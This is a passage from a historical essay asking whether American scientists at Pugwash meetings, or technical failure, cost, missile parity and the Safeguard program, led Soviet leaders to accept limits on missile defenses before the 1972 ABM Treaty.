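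In their explanation, American scientists concluded that missile defenses would speed up the arms race and convinced Soviet colleagues of this at the Pugwash conferences and smaller meetings. Those colleagues took the argument to Soviet leaders, who agreed to limit ABM systems because of it. Adler also stressed that the American government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, so in his account Soviet leaders could have heard the argument from diplomats. Evangelista's account depends much more on Soviet scientists.

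### The American experts

Good evidence supports the American part of this account. Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how the United States could survive a nuclear attack. He later wrote, in a passage Adler quotes, that the study convinced him it "was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. Wiesner, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York advised Johnson against a heavy defense in January 1967. All four had served on President Eisenhower's first science advisory committee, as had Bethe.

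These experts knew the officials well. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists Wiesner, Kissinger and Rostow among the participants in an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who later led the American side in talks with Soviet scientists, also attended.

The American experts also disagreed among themselves. Brennan edited the 1961 book containing what Adler considers the best short statement of the economist Thomas Schelling's arms control theory, but he later championed missile defense. A Soviet scientist who wanted to reject the case against ABM systems could have found well-qualified Americans to support him.

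### From Udaipur to the study group

The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and American scientists almost their first chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in 1955, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one in 1957. The Soviet party leadership decided who could go. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites a letter of January 1960 in which the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed sending a delegation to Geneva. The Central Committee's Secretariat considered the proposal four weeks later. According to a review essay from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, critics in the West called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hard-liners thought it served Western imperialism.

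In January 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defense at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Ruina was an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Gell-Mann was a physicist who later won the Nobel Prize. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that ABM systems would not stop a determined attacker and would set off a race between offense and defense, and proposed a treaty to limit them. Foster had made much the same proposal to Dobrynin over lunch on 16 January, so the official and unofficial approaches began within weeks of each other.

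Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy who led the Soviet Pugwash delegation, was deeply skeptical at first. Evangelista reports that he grew more sympathetic later in 1964, after further informal meetings with the Americans. This is the most specific evidence that anyone on the Soviet side changed his mind. It comes from Ruina and Doty, two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after the change. They were recalling events from more than two decades earlier when Evangelista interviewed them in 1988 and 1993.

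In 1983, after President Reagan proposed a new missile defense program, a group of Soviet scientists gave a similar account in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control organization. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defense was futile and counterproductive. That is a few years after the change in Millionshchikov's views that Evangelista describes. The group was also asking whether the Americans still held this view, which gave them a reason to present the Soviet physicists as fully convinced.

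The conferences did not convert everyone who attended. Talensky, who also went to them, published his defense of ABM systems nine months after Udaipur. According to Evangelista, a leading scientist in the Soviet delegation to a 1967 conference argued for limiting ABM systems, a military official in the delegation argued against it, and the dispute came to the attention of Soviet political leaders. Soviet delegations usually kept to an approved position, so this open disagreement suggests that at least one senior scientist held his view strongly and that the government had not settled the question.

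### Moscow, December 1967

*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential record from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives the fullest account of what the two sides said to each other. It covers three days of talks at the House of Scientists in Moscow, beginning on 28 December 1967, six months after Glassboro. Doty and Millionshchikov chaired the group that met there, a small Soviet-American offshoot of Pugwash that studied disarmament. Doty opened by regretting how little contact the group had had in the previous three years. The Soviet government's first inquiry about joint limits, in March 1966, therefore came when these scientists were seldom meeting.

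The Americans had proposed discussing whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defenses. Millionshchikov said he accepted the American agenda, then read out a different one that included "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin". The main speakers took the following positions on missile defense.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Doty | Both governments seem determined to build light defenses. These are tolerable if they stay thin, but neither side can be sure that they will |
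| Ruina | The planned American system could handle only a few objects and is meant for China, though Soviet policy also influenced the decision to build it |
| Wiesner | If both sides cut their missiles to a low number, defenses would be extremely unsettling. They would be safe only if offensive missiles were gone |
| George Rathjens, an American arms control specialist | Poseidon and the new ICBMs with multiple warheads are the American response to Soviet ABM systems, and perhaps an overreaction |
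| Shchukin | ABM systems did not cause multiple warheads. Improving one's defenses is perfectly moral |
| Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet weapons scientist | Defenses can affect how many missiles the other side builds, but not the search for better ones |
| Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian | The two countries should limit offense and defense together |
| Lev Artsimovich, head of Soviet fusion research | The Soviets draw no distinction between thin and thick systems |
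| Millionshchikov | An absolutely thick defense is inconceivable, so every system is relatively thin |

Shchukin, the missile defense theorist who had lectured Timerbaev, was the most knowledgeable opponent the Americans faced, although they may not have realized it. They misspelled his name throughout the record and identified him as an academician from an electrical engineering institute in Leningrad. He asked whether the Americans were claiming that ABM systems had triggered the MIRV, and said that if so he disagreed. Rathjens replied that ABM systems had triggered it, and that this was happening in the United States.

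Rathjens had the better evidence, since he was describing his own country's programs and McNamara had told Johnson the same thing in private. But Shchukin's doubt was reasonable, because the MIRV was also useful for destroying missile silos. He and Blagonravov already accepted, however, an important part of the American argument, that a defense on one side could affect how many missiles the other side had.

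Shchukin also objected to the American idea of a safe, thin system. He said that a defense too weak to affect the balance between offense and defense would be a "cobweb" that could not stop a missile attack at all. He thought a system aimed at third countries would always be ambiguous. Ruina and Doty had no good reply, because their own government had announced such a system three months earlier. Wiesner had criticized that decision in Look magazine, and he told the Soviets that as an engineer he would much rather have the job of defeating a defense than of building one.

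The agenda item is weaker evidence that the Soviets had changed their minds than it looks. On the last day, Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he really wanted to discuss how to keep ABM systems thin. Millionshchikov said yes, but added that "our information is also too thin" for details. Artsimovich said that the people who had introduced the distinction between thin and thick should perhaps have given it some thought. Von Hippel names Artsimovich and Millionshchikov as the two scientists who helped persuade their government, yet neither argued at this meeting that missile defenses cause arms races. The Soviet Union also already had something close to a thin system around Moscow, so keeping ABM systems thin would have required little change from it.

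### Who had changed his mind?

The Soviets at the meeting thought the Americans had changed their position. Khvostov was pleased to hear them discuss offense and defense together, which he said was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Shchukin called the change interesting and hopeful. Wiesner did not dispute this. In a paper for the meeting, he wrote that Americans had previously proposed banning missile defenses, that the Soviets preferred to consider offensive and defensive weapons together, and that "this is the practical problem". He listed four possibilities: an uncontrolled race, a ban on defenses with a freeze on offensive weapons, a ban on defenses with cuts in offensive weapons, and limits on offensive weapons with a limited deployment of defenses.

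Khvostov chose the last of these, and in 1972 the two governments signed agreements of that kind. So by the end of 1967 the American scientists had already given up the proposal that Ruina and Gell-Mann took to Udaipur. The 1972 agreements owed something to Soviet objections as well as to American arguments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence ran only from Washington to Moscow.

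Millionshchikov's recollection fits poorly with Evangelista's account. He told the meeting that when he heard Ruina argue for a ban on missile defenses in 1964, the Soviet side opposed the idea and did not even think it needed analysis. They assumed that nobody could ban defenses without dealing with offensive weapons. With the memory of the Second World War still vivid, he said, the Soviets could not have put the idea to their public, "let alone to ourselves". He did not mention any change in the Soviet view later that year. He said instead that his American colleagues had changed their views, and that he was very satisfied with that.

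Millionshchikov may have been hiding what he thought. Several Soviet observers, including government officials, sat silently at the back of the room, and a vice-president of the Academy would not have told that audience that the Americans had changed his mind. But he could also have come to agree with the Americans that defenses drive an arms race while still thinking a ban on defenses alone was unfair. Novikov at the Foreign Ministry apparently held both views. If Millionshchikov did too, the Americans' memory of him as a convert and the record of December 1967 could both be accurate.

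Kissinger, the most famous participant, played little part in the case against missile defense. He spoke about Vietnam, nuclear proliferation and US-Soviet relations, and the record contains no remark by him on missile defense. He listened to Ruina and Wiesner for three days, but they do not seem to have persuaded him either, since he advised Nixon against an ABM ban in 1969.

The group did not reach a joint position but agreed on eleven questions for further study, beginning with whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on ABM defenses. Bernd Kubbig (1998) examined sources on Pugwash that nobody had evaluated systematically, and found evidence that Pugwash was important as a place for communication but also had limitations. The Moscow meeting fits that judgment, since the participants understood each other much better than Kosygin and McNamara had at Glassboro but left almost everything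 unresolved.

### Reaching the leaders

Evangelista points out that Soviet scientists' prestige gave them privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete for attention with many other groups. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, said that the Academy was very powerful and partly responsible for military development. He called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure".

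Evangelista identifies several ways the argument could have reached the Soviet leaders. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal or institutional connections to Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to members of the commission that dealt with arms control. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, was close to the leadership and argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. He also gave the visiting Americans lunch on the last day of their talks in December 1967. One of the Soviet participants in Pugwash was a KGB officer, who could have reported to the leaders directly.

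All of this shows that scientists had the opportunity to persuade Soviet leaders, but there is very little evidence of what any of them told a Soviet leader about missile defense. Matthew Evangelista searched the Soviet archives for such evidence, and they held less than one might hope, according to an interviewer's notes (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). In his *Pugwash literature review* (2019), Paul Rubinson mentions the privacy of the conferences and the organization's complex structure as obstacles to research. The lack of documents is therefore not strong evidence that the conversations never happened, but it does mean that most of the case for them is inferred from who knew whom.

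Millionshchikov left two statements on the subject. In Moscow in 1967 he said it would be premature to take the scientists' questions to the government. If he recommended this to one of its leaders, he said, he would be examined like a student, and he did not like being unable to answer. This suggests that he could have approached a leader but had not yet raised these questions with one. His government had by then been asking about joint limits for almost two years.

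The other statement is more favorable to the scientists. In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy on the first fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista found the draft among Millionshchikov's papers. It says that Pugwash participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that handled these problems through official channels, and it names the ABM Treaty as one of six agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. Millionshchikov was in a position to know, but he also led the Soviet branch of the movement whose achievements he was reporting. At the Moscow meeting another Soviet academician, Aleksandr Vinogradov, had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

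The organization made similar claims about itself. Its July 1964 newsletter noted that the ideas discussed at its conferences closely matched those discussed at the official disarmament talks in Geneva (Pugwash 1964), and in October 1976 it counted the ABM Treaty among its contributions (Pugwash 1976). The match is weak evidence that the conferences influenced the talks, because ideas also passed from governments to the conferences. When Khvostov spoke in Moscow of a nuclear "umbrella", a minimum force that each side would keep during disarmament, he was defending an official Soviet proposal.

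The best-documented route from Pugwash to the Soviet leadership was through the Foreign Ministry, where Timerbaev collected American appeals. But his collection also included Foster's official approach, and it is impossible to say how much the scientists' appeals mattered.

### Sakharov's letter

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and still worked on nuclear weapons, sent a secret letter to the party's Central Committee on 21 July 1967, four weeks after Glassboro. He urged the government to take up the American proposal for a moratorium on ABM systems and asked for permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper.

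The party leadership refused to let Sakharov, one of the country's best weapons designers, argue publicly for a moratorium on missile defense. He made the case against missile defense again in his 1968 essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which circulated in the Soviet Union without official approval and appeared in The New York Times that July. The authorities then barred him from secret work. There is no evidence that his letter to the leadership affected the Soviet position, although officials may still have noticed his opinion.

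Sakharov reached his conclusion outside the Pugwash circle, since his work kept him away from foreigners. The interviewer in Ruth Adams's *Reflections 1957-2003* remarked that Sakharov, judging from his memoirs, seemed hardly aware that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov thought as he did. The American argument was available in print, and a Soviet physicist could work out much of it for himself. Evangelista recognizes this but considers people like Sakharov unusually independent. For more cautious scientists, repeated conversations with Americans they trusted were probably more persuasive than anything they could read.

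### Would the leaders have agreed anyway?

American and British officials had been making the argument directly to Soviet leaders, who therefore did not need to hear it from scientists. Nazarkin writes that American reasons reached Soviet leaders "in the long run", and he begins his account of this with Foster's lunch. Kosygin could restate the argument by February 1967, ten months before the scientists met in Moscow.

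However, hearing an argument from a rival government is different from hearing it from one's own experts. Kosygin had doubted Britain's motives, and Dobrynin had complained that diplomats could not answer technical objections. Millionshchikov or Artsimovich could have answered them. If the scientists made a difference, it was probably by assuring leaders that the American argument was sound and not a trick. This would have mattered most between 1967 and 1970, when the leaders were deciding what limits to accept.

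By November 1969 Semenov was telling the Americans in Helsinki that ABM systems were destabilizing. Evangelista takes such language as a sign that someone had taught Soviet leaders the argument about stability. Semenov's words show that Soviet officials knew the argument, but they might have used it without believing it. They wanted an agreement and knew what the Americans found convincing. They also wanted to stop a new American ABM program, and the easiest way to criticize it was in terms the Americans had invented.

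The answer depends largely on what the Soviet leaders expected from their own technology. If all their technical advisers had told them that an effective defense was out of reach, they had almost nothing to lose by giving up a national system, and would probably have done so to get an agreement with Washington whether or not they thought defenses were destabilizing. If they were still hopeful about the technology, they were giving up something they valued, and the American scientists' warnings become a much better explanation for why. On the available evidence, the two possibilities seem about equally likely.

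Even in the second case, the scientists' influence was limited. Without them, the Soviet government might not have accepted very low limits on missile defense as readily as it did in April 1970, but hard bargaining over offensive weapons might still have produced some kind of treaty. Convincing Brezhnev would not have been enough, since by Dobrynin's account a decision needed a majority of the Politburo. The claim of "considerable success" in Evangelista's 1995 article concerns the 1980s, when Gorbachev took a personal interest in what scientists told him.

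Pugwash is also a poor guide to how often unofficial talks work, because people study it for the treaty that followed and its Soviet participants were unusually well connected. Estimating the usual effect of such talks would require counting the ones that led to nothing, including many at Pugwash. A single successful case is more useful for showing how influence might work. Here, scientists met repeatedly over several years, came to trust each other, and had a government at home that was already considering what they recommended.

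## Did technology, cost, parity and the American program change the Soviet decision?

Soviet leaders could have agreed to limit missile defense without believing that it caused arms races. Their engineers may have failed to design a defense that worked, or the country may have been unwilling to pay for one. By 1970 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so limiting weapons no longer meant accepting second place. The United States had also started building a missile defense, which Moscow may have wanted to stop. Historians have better evidence for these pressures than for what scientists told members of the Politburo.

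### What the Moscow system could do

According to Podvig's dissertation on missile defense in relations between the two countries, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (2004), Soviet marshals first asked for a defense against ballistic missiles in August 1953. Shchukin, later a SALT delegate, chaired the commission that compared the earliest designs. In March 1961 Grigory Kisunko's engineers shot down a medium-range missile over a test range in Kazakhstan, and in October 1962 builders started work on his system around Moscow. The armed forces had turned down two earlier versions as too complicated. After the first review, in 1959, someone remarked that nobody could manage such a project without Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who had run the atomic bomb program before Stalin's successors executed him.

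By 1964 the plan called for 16 firing complexes, in pairs at eight sites around Moscow. Each complex had eight launchers, for a total of 128 interceptors, and would fire two salvos to destroy one incoming missile. The full system could therefore stop at most 16 warheads. The Soviet Union finished only half of it, with 64 launchers, which lowers the figure to eight. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar estimate of six to eight ICBMs, a plausible size for an attack when Soviet planners conceived the system in 1959. Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now* reports that by early 1968 the US Air Force was aiming more than 100 Minuteman missiles at Soviet missile defenses alone, though some would have hit radars and air defenses far from Moscow.

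MIRVs made the mismatch worse. A Minuteman III carried three warheads and a Poseidon missile could carry ten. If each warhead needed its own firing complex, one Minuteman III would have tied up three of the eight complexes, and one Poseidon could have carried more warheads than the whole system could engage.

Decoys were an older problem for the Moscow system, whose interceptors worked only above the atmosphere, where balloons can pass for warheads. It had no short-range interceptor like the American Sprint to back them up. American work on decoys sped up in 1961 as new intelligence on Soviet missile defense came in, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff told Rostow that a "very small number of missiles" with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. Soviet engineers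 had good reason to agree, because they were making decoys too and had a set ready for their heavy SS-9 missile by 1967.

The radars were another weakness because they left some approaches to the city uncovered and were vulnerable to blackout. Soviet engineers had studied blackout with high-altitude nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962. Podvig concludes that the tests showed how hard interception would be after such explosions, while O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, reports that the explosions did not affect the test system at all. Even if O'Connor is right, there were only five explosions, a much milder test than a large attack would be.

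### What Soviet reviewers concluded

Kisunko's bureau also proposed a system called Aurora to defend the whole country, first Moscow, then the rest of the European part, then the Asian part. It was supposed to stop up to 300 warheads, each traveling among decoys. To tell the warheads from the decoys, the defenders would set off a nuclear explosion near them and watch how each object reacted. Between 1965 and 1970 Soviet officials reviewed Aurora, its rivals and the Moscow system several times.

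| Date | Who reviewed what | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | The Defense Council, on Aurora | Expensive, with no solution to the decoy problem; the designers should try again |
| September 1967 | A commission from several ministries, on Aurora and two rival radar designs | Rejected, because none could pick out decoys |
| November and December 1968 | Two expert councils, on a plan to upgrade the Moscow system in stages | Rejected, because it could not handle decoys or a large attack |
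| Winter of 1969–70 | Chief designers, officers, industry officials and academicians, on all missile defense work | Nobody can build a defense of the whole country; a system to stop a single target is worth developing |
| 1970 | An assessment of the Moscow system against MIRVs | It could not protect the city from even one missile |

When Kosygin defended missile defense at Glassboro in June 1967, the Soviet program was in trouble. That same month, Soviet officials criticized its designers for missing deadlines and decided to set up the commission that rejected Aurora in September. But the government had not given up on a national defense. Podvig finds that people in the program took the rejection as a chance to start again on a large scale, and in May 1968 the government put Kisunko in charge of developing a national system. A conference ruled out such a system between the first round of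 SALT, in Helsinki, and the second, in Vienna. In Vienna, the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest in defending only the capitals.

The CIA reached a similar conclusion in an August 1970 memorandum quoted by Burr. It found that the Soviets had greatly reduced their plans for Moscow, probably because they recognized that "saturation" or "exhaustion" could defeat the system. An attacker saturates a defense by sending more objects at once than it can handle, and exhausts it by making it use up its interceptors. The CIA inferred this motive from the cutback, but the Soviet reviews support the inference. In 1965 the CIA had estimated that Soviet defenses could cover 20 to 30 areas by 1975. Instead, the Soviet Union built half a system, around Moscow alone, and stopped before any treaty required it to.

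After trials of the Moscow system ended in March 1971, the radio industry wanted the armed forces to accept it, but the officers insisted on sending it back for more work. In a compromise that June, the military took over the system without formally accepting it, and construction stopped. Trial operation began in December 1974. According to Podvig, the launchers only ever held dummies. O'Connor describes a similar arrangement for an upgraded version of the late 1970s, with dummies on the launchers and the real interceptors stored nearby.

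A 1985 Soviet memorandum says the upgraded version could stop "a single ballistic missile from some directions". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a research website that translated the memorandum, takes this to mean a single warhead. The upgraded system could also stop up to six Pershing II missiles, a shorter-range type based in West Germany. There was little reason to understate the system's abilities in an internal paper, so the original version was probably no better.

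Podvig takes most details of the reviews from a single Russian source, but the halted construction and the 1985 memorandum are consistent with those details. Soviet leaders in 1970 probably thought they were giving up a national defense they could not have built anyway. That weakens the case that American scientists persuaded them to give up something they valued.

However, a government can stop building a defense without signing a treaty, so technical failure does not explain why Moscow wanted a treaty. It also does not explain why Moscow was willing to go without a thin defense against China, which would have been easier. In June 1969 the Pentagon told Kissinger that two new Soviet radars were consistent with plans for a missile defense against China (Department of Defense, *Soviet ABM Developments*, 1969). Less than a year later the Soviet delegation was interested in an agreement that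 ruled out defending any city but Moscow.

The technical explanation also overlaps with McNamara's argument. An engineer who thinks decoys and MIRVs will always defeat interceptors already accepts that an attacker can offset a defense. McNamara also argued that both countries would end up poorer and no safer, but Soviet reviewers could reject Aurora without having an opinion on that claim.

### What missile defense cost

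A nationwide missile defense would have competed for money with housing, farming and the rest of the armed forces, but the system around Moscow cost too little to cause that problem. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director that November, estimated that the Moscow system took 100 million rubles, or $165 million, of the 1967 budget. The Soviet Union spent twice as many rubles on the Tallinn air defense network and three times as many on interceptor aircraft.

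Aurora would have cost far more than the Moscow system. Its designers wanted it to stop 300 warheads, almost 19 times as many as the full Moscow system. If yearly spending had risen in proportion, it would have reached about 1.9 billion rubles, two and a half times what the Soviet Union spent in 1967 on the Moscow system, Tallinn, interceptor aircraft and missile submarines combined. This estimate is rough, because a larger system could have shared some radars but would have needed a way to recognize decoys, which nobody had.

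The best evidence that cost mattered is an American intelligence estimate of October 1968, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968). It described missile defense as potentially the most expensive single military program the Soviet Union faced. A sizable new deployment would probably have pushed spending on strategic defense well above spending on strategic attack by the mid-1970s. The analysts believed Soviet leaders were increasingly concerned that military spending was holding back the economy, and that this was a major reason the leaders decided to discuss arms control. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the buildup on the Chinese border had also increased the army's needs.

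Some Soviet evidence supports this. The Defense Council complained about Aurora's cost in 1965, and Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that everyone in Moscow wanted money. But the council let work on Aurora continue, and the 1968 estimate projected that total military spending would keep rising. CIA notes from November 1967 reported that Soviet military leaders had recently got their way with the Politburo because the political and economic climate favored them.

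Cost also does not explain why Soviet leaders were more willing to limit defenses than missiles. They added more than 400 ICBMs between mid-1968 and mid-1970, when they were supposedly worried about the budget. They seem to have been willing to pay for weapons they expected to work. Cost probably counted against missile defense mainly because nobody could show that Aurora would stop an American attack.

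### Catching up in missiles

In 1965 the Soviet Union had 220 ICBMs. Podvig points out that American planners could hope at the time to destroy much of the Soviet force in a first strike. The Soviets began deploying two new types of ICBM in large numbers in 1966, and the United States had stopped adding launchers by 1967. The Soviet figures below are rounded Western estimates for the middle of each year.

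| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US submarine missiles | Soviet submarine missiles | Soviet total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,054 | 570 | 656 | 110 | 40% |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 860 | 656 | 120 | 57% |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,030 | 656 | 200 | 72% |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 656 | 300 | 94% |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,510 | 656 | 450 | 115% |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,530 | 656 | 500 | 119% |

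Garwin and Bethe counted only about 30 Soviet submarine missiles in 1967, probably because they left out short-range missiles on older submarines. Podvig, who includes these, gives 104 for 1965.

In mid-1967, the freeze that Johnson's government wanted would have held the Soviet Union to 40 percent of the American missile total. In mid-1970 the same freeze would have held it to 94 percent, and a year later it would have preserved a Soviet lead. The change in numbers alone could therefore explain why Moscow rejected the idea in 1967 and accepted something like it in 1972. When the American delegation proposed a ceiling of 1,710 missiles for each side in August 1970, the United States already had that many and the Soviet Union had about 100 fewer.

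Parity also made missile defense less important to Soviet leaders. While their nuclear force was small, they had to fear an American first strike backed by an American defense, and defending Moscow partly made up for that weakness. As the force grew, they could rely more on retaliation. Podvig argues that the Soviet side had always seen the American lead in offensive weapons, rather than missile defense, as the main problem.

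The two sides were equal only in launchers. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, follows the usual view in dating Soviet nuclear parity to the 1970s, but *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, shows that parity depended heavily on what was counted. The notes list an expected criticism that the agreement on offensive weapons ratified Soviet superiority in missiles. They also state that the United States had more warheads, and that MIRVs would raise the number on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. The United States also had about 450 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 190. Soviet leaders accepted a freeze on launchers while they were still well behind in warheads, so they did not insist on equality in everything.

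Parity explains well why the Soviet Union was willing to freeze offensive missiles. It explains much less about the limits on defenses, because two equal powers could also have agreed to build a dozen defended sites each. According to Podvig, the Soviet delegation said early in SALT that it could accept a complete ban on missile defense, partial limits or no limits at all. Something other than parity must have led the two governments to settle on so little defense.

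### Sentinel and Safeguard

McNamara announced Sentinel, the light defense against China, on 18 September 1967, in a San Francisco speech that was mostly an argument against a heavy defense. The Johnson administration did what it could to show Moscow that Sentinel was not aimed at the Soviet Union. But Podvig writes that Pentagon leaders also hoped the program would help persuade Moscow to start the talks that Kosygin had put off at Glassboro. These aims conflicted, since Soviet leaders who believed Sentinel was harmless to them had no reason to make concessions to stop it.

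The Army planned to put some of the Sentinel sites near large cities, and many residents objected to having nuclear-armed missiles in their suburbs. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same kinds of interceptor and radar for a different purpose. Burr describes a plan for 12 sites. The first two would protect Minuteman silos near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. Later sites would protect cities against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

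*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, states that Safeguard's main purpose was to give American negotiators leverage in SALT. Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, lobbied Congress for the program and then joined the SALT delegation. The book reports that he favored missile defense for its own sake but was also happy for the government to trade it away.

The Senate came close to ending Safeguard on 6 August 1969. Senators split 50 to 50 on an amendment that would have cut off the program's funding. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment, which would have failed on a tie anyway.

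### Trading away Safeguard

Nixon and Kissinger argued that Moscow would limit its weapons only if the United States had something to give up in return. They called Safeguard a bargaining chip. On this view, fear that the richer and technically stronger United States would win a race to build missile defenses was enough to make Soviet leaders accept limits, even if they did not think such defenses were bad in general.

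Some evidence suggests that these factors did change the Soviet decision. At lunch with Smith in February 1970, Dobrynin and Vorontsov kept returning to Safeguard. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), an intelligence estimate written ten years after the ABM Treaty, concluded that Moscow had expected the treaty to keep the United States from building an extensive defense of its Minuteman silos. The Soviets probably also judged that their own defenses could not protect important targets through at least the 1970s. They hoped to continue their own research while the Americans slowed down. The estimate gives the opinion of American analysts and quotes no Soviet leader on the subject.

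It also suggests why Soviet leaders might have feared an American defense after giving up on a national one themselves. Even a partial defense can save some missiles for retaliation, as General Batov had said of the Soviet force. Soviet generals could therefore worry that Safeguard might work even if Soviet engineers were right about Aurora's failings.

The main difficulty is that Congress did not want to pay for an ABM race. Kissinger's office admitted in its notes of May 1972 that "we could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances." Even a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. This made the argument circular, because Congress was funding Safeguard so that Nixon could trade it away, and might have stopped if the talks had failed. Congress also refused to fund a site at Washington. Newspapers reported all of this, and Nitze thought Soviet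 leaders followed American politics closely enough to use it in the negotiations. They could have waited for Congress to stop the program.

But waiting would have been a gamble. The Senate was evenly divided in 1969 and could have shifted in favor of missile defense after an election or a crisis, and work on two sites was already under way. If Soviet leaders saw only a one-in-five chance that the United States would build a large defense, a treaty that removed this danger would still have been worth a fifth as much to them as one that stopped a program certain to go ahead. The treaty required them to give up a national defense that their own experts had judged impossible, but let them keep the one around Moscow. Safeguard's weak support in Congress reduced what Nixon could ask for in return for limiting it, but the program still had some bargaining value.

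The Americans overestimated the Soviet missile defense program, so Soviet leaders may well have overestimated Safeguard too. Notes from Kissinger's office described the Soviet Union as "in full production" of ABMs and as a country that could have deployed a comprehensive system without an agreement. But construction around Moscow had stopped eleven months earlier, and Soviet experts had ruled out a national system more than a year before that. Each government made concessions to prevent a defense that the other was unlikely to build.

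### What each explanation predicts about timing

If only one of these pressures had shaped Soviet policy, when Moscow became willing to accept tight limits should have depended on which one it was.

| Explanation | When Moscow should have been willing | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | After Aurora's rejection in September 1967, and especially after the winter of 1969–70 | Moscow was already asking about joint limits in March 1966, when work on Aurora had just been approved |
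| Cost | Whenever leaders had to decide on a national system, in 1965 or 1967–68 | Spending on missiles kept rising, and specific limits did not come up until 1970 |
| Parity | Around 1970 for a freeze on missiles, with no clear date for defenses | Moscow agreed to talks in July 1968, when it had 57 percent of the American total |
| American program | After September 1967, and especially after August 1969, with less interest as support in Congress weakened | The Soviets repeated their offer in August 1970 and pressed for an ABM agreement in 1971 |

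Explanations based on technology, parity and the American program all predict a change around the winter of 1969–70, so we cannot use the date of the Soviet response in Vienna to choose among them. The stability argument also fits that date. Podvig reports that many in the group that prepared Soviet negotiating positions first encountered the argument that defenses could be destabilizing when officials reviewed the results of the first SALT round. At the same time, the designers were concluding that a national defense was impossible.

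None of the four explanations (technology, cost, parity and the American program) accounts well for the inquiry of March 1966. The United States had not yet decided to deploy an ABM system, the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles, and its government had just told Kisunko to redesign Aurora. But the inquiry did not commit Moscow to anything, and Novikov at the Foreign Ministry already doubted that a national defense would work.

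The Soviet push in early 1971 for an ABM agreement before one on offensive weapons is harder to explain by technology alone. If Moscow had only given up on its own defense, it could have stopped building and waited. The Soviet Union was passing the United States in missile numbers and still adding more, so it had good reason to delay limits on offense. It had reason to hurry an agreement on defense only if it wanted to stop the American program, Safeguard. Technical failure therefore best explains why Moscow accepted so little defense for itself, and Safeguard best explains why it wanted a treaty that also bound the United States.

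## Did Soviet leaders accept mutual vulnerability, and did the agreement last?

By 1972 the Soviet government had practical reasons to sign the ABM Treaty, whether or not McNamara's argument had convinced anyone in Moscow. The government's behavior over the following decades is therefore better evidence of what its leaders believed than its decision to sign.

McNamara predicted that each side would offset the other's missile defense. He also believed that both countries were safer if each stayed open to the other's retaliation, a condition called mutual vulnerability. Soviet leaders could have accepted his prediction while rejecting the idea that mutual vulnerability made them safer.

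Soviet leaders who accepted mutual vulnerability would have stopped trying to protect their territory, given up plans to strike first, and worried about threats to America's ability to retaliate as well as their own. Leaders who only found the ABM Treaty useful would have defended it while it restrained the United States, kept working on their own defenses, and abandoned it once it no longer served their interests. Soviet opposition to an American defense is consistent with either explanation, because every government wants to protect its own ability to retaliate.

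### What the generals and designers remembered

The fullest evidence comes from interviews that Hines, a former US Army officer, conducted in the early 1990s with retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials. Hines analyzes them in a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The Pentagon paid for the research, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull presented for the contractor BDM in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

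The officers rejected the judgment. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet Union never accepted vulnerability as desirable. He called mutual assured destruction a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched or do enough damage. Vitaly Tsygichko, who modeled nuclear war for military intelligence, gave Hines the impression that Soviet strategists had never considered whether they ought to accept mutual assured destruction.

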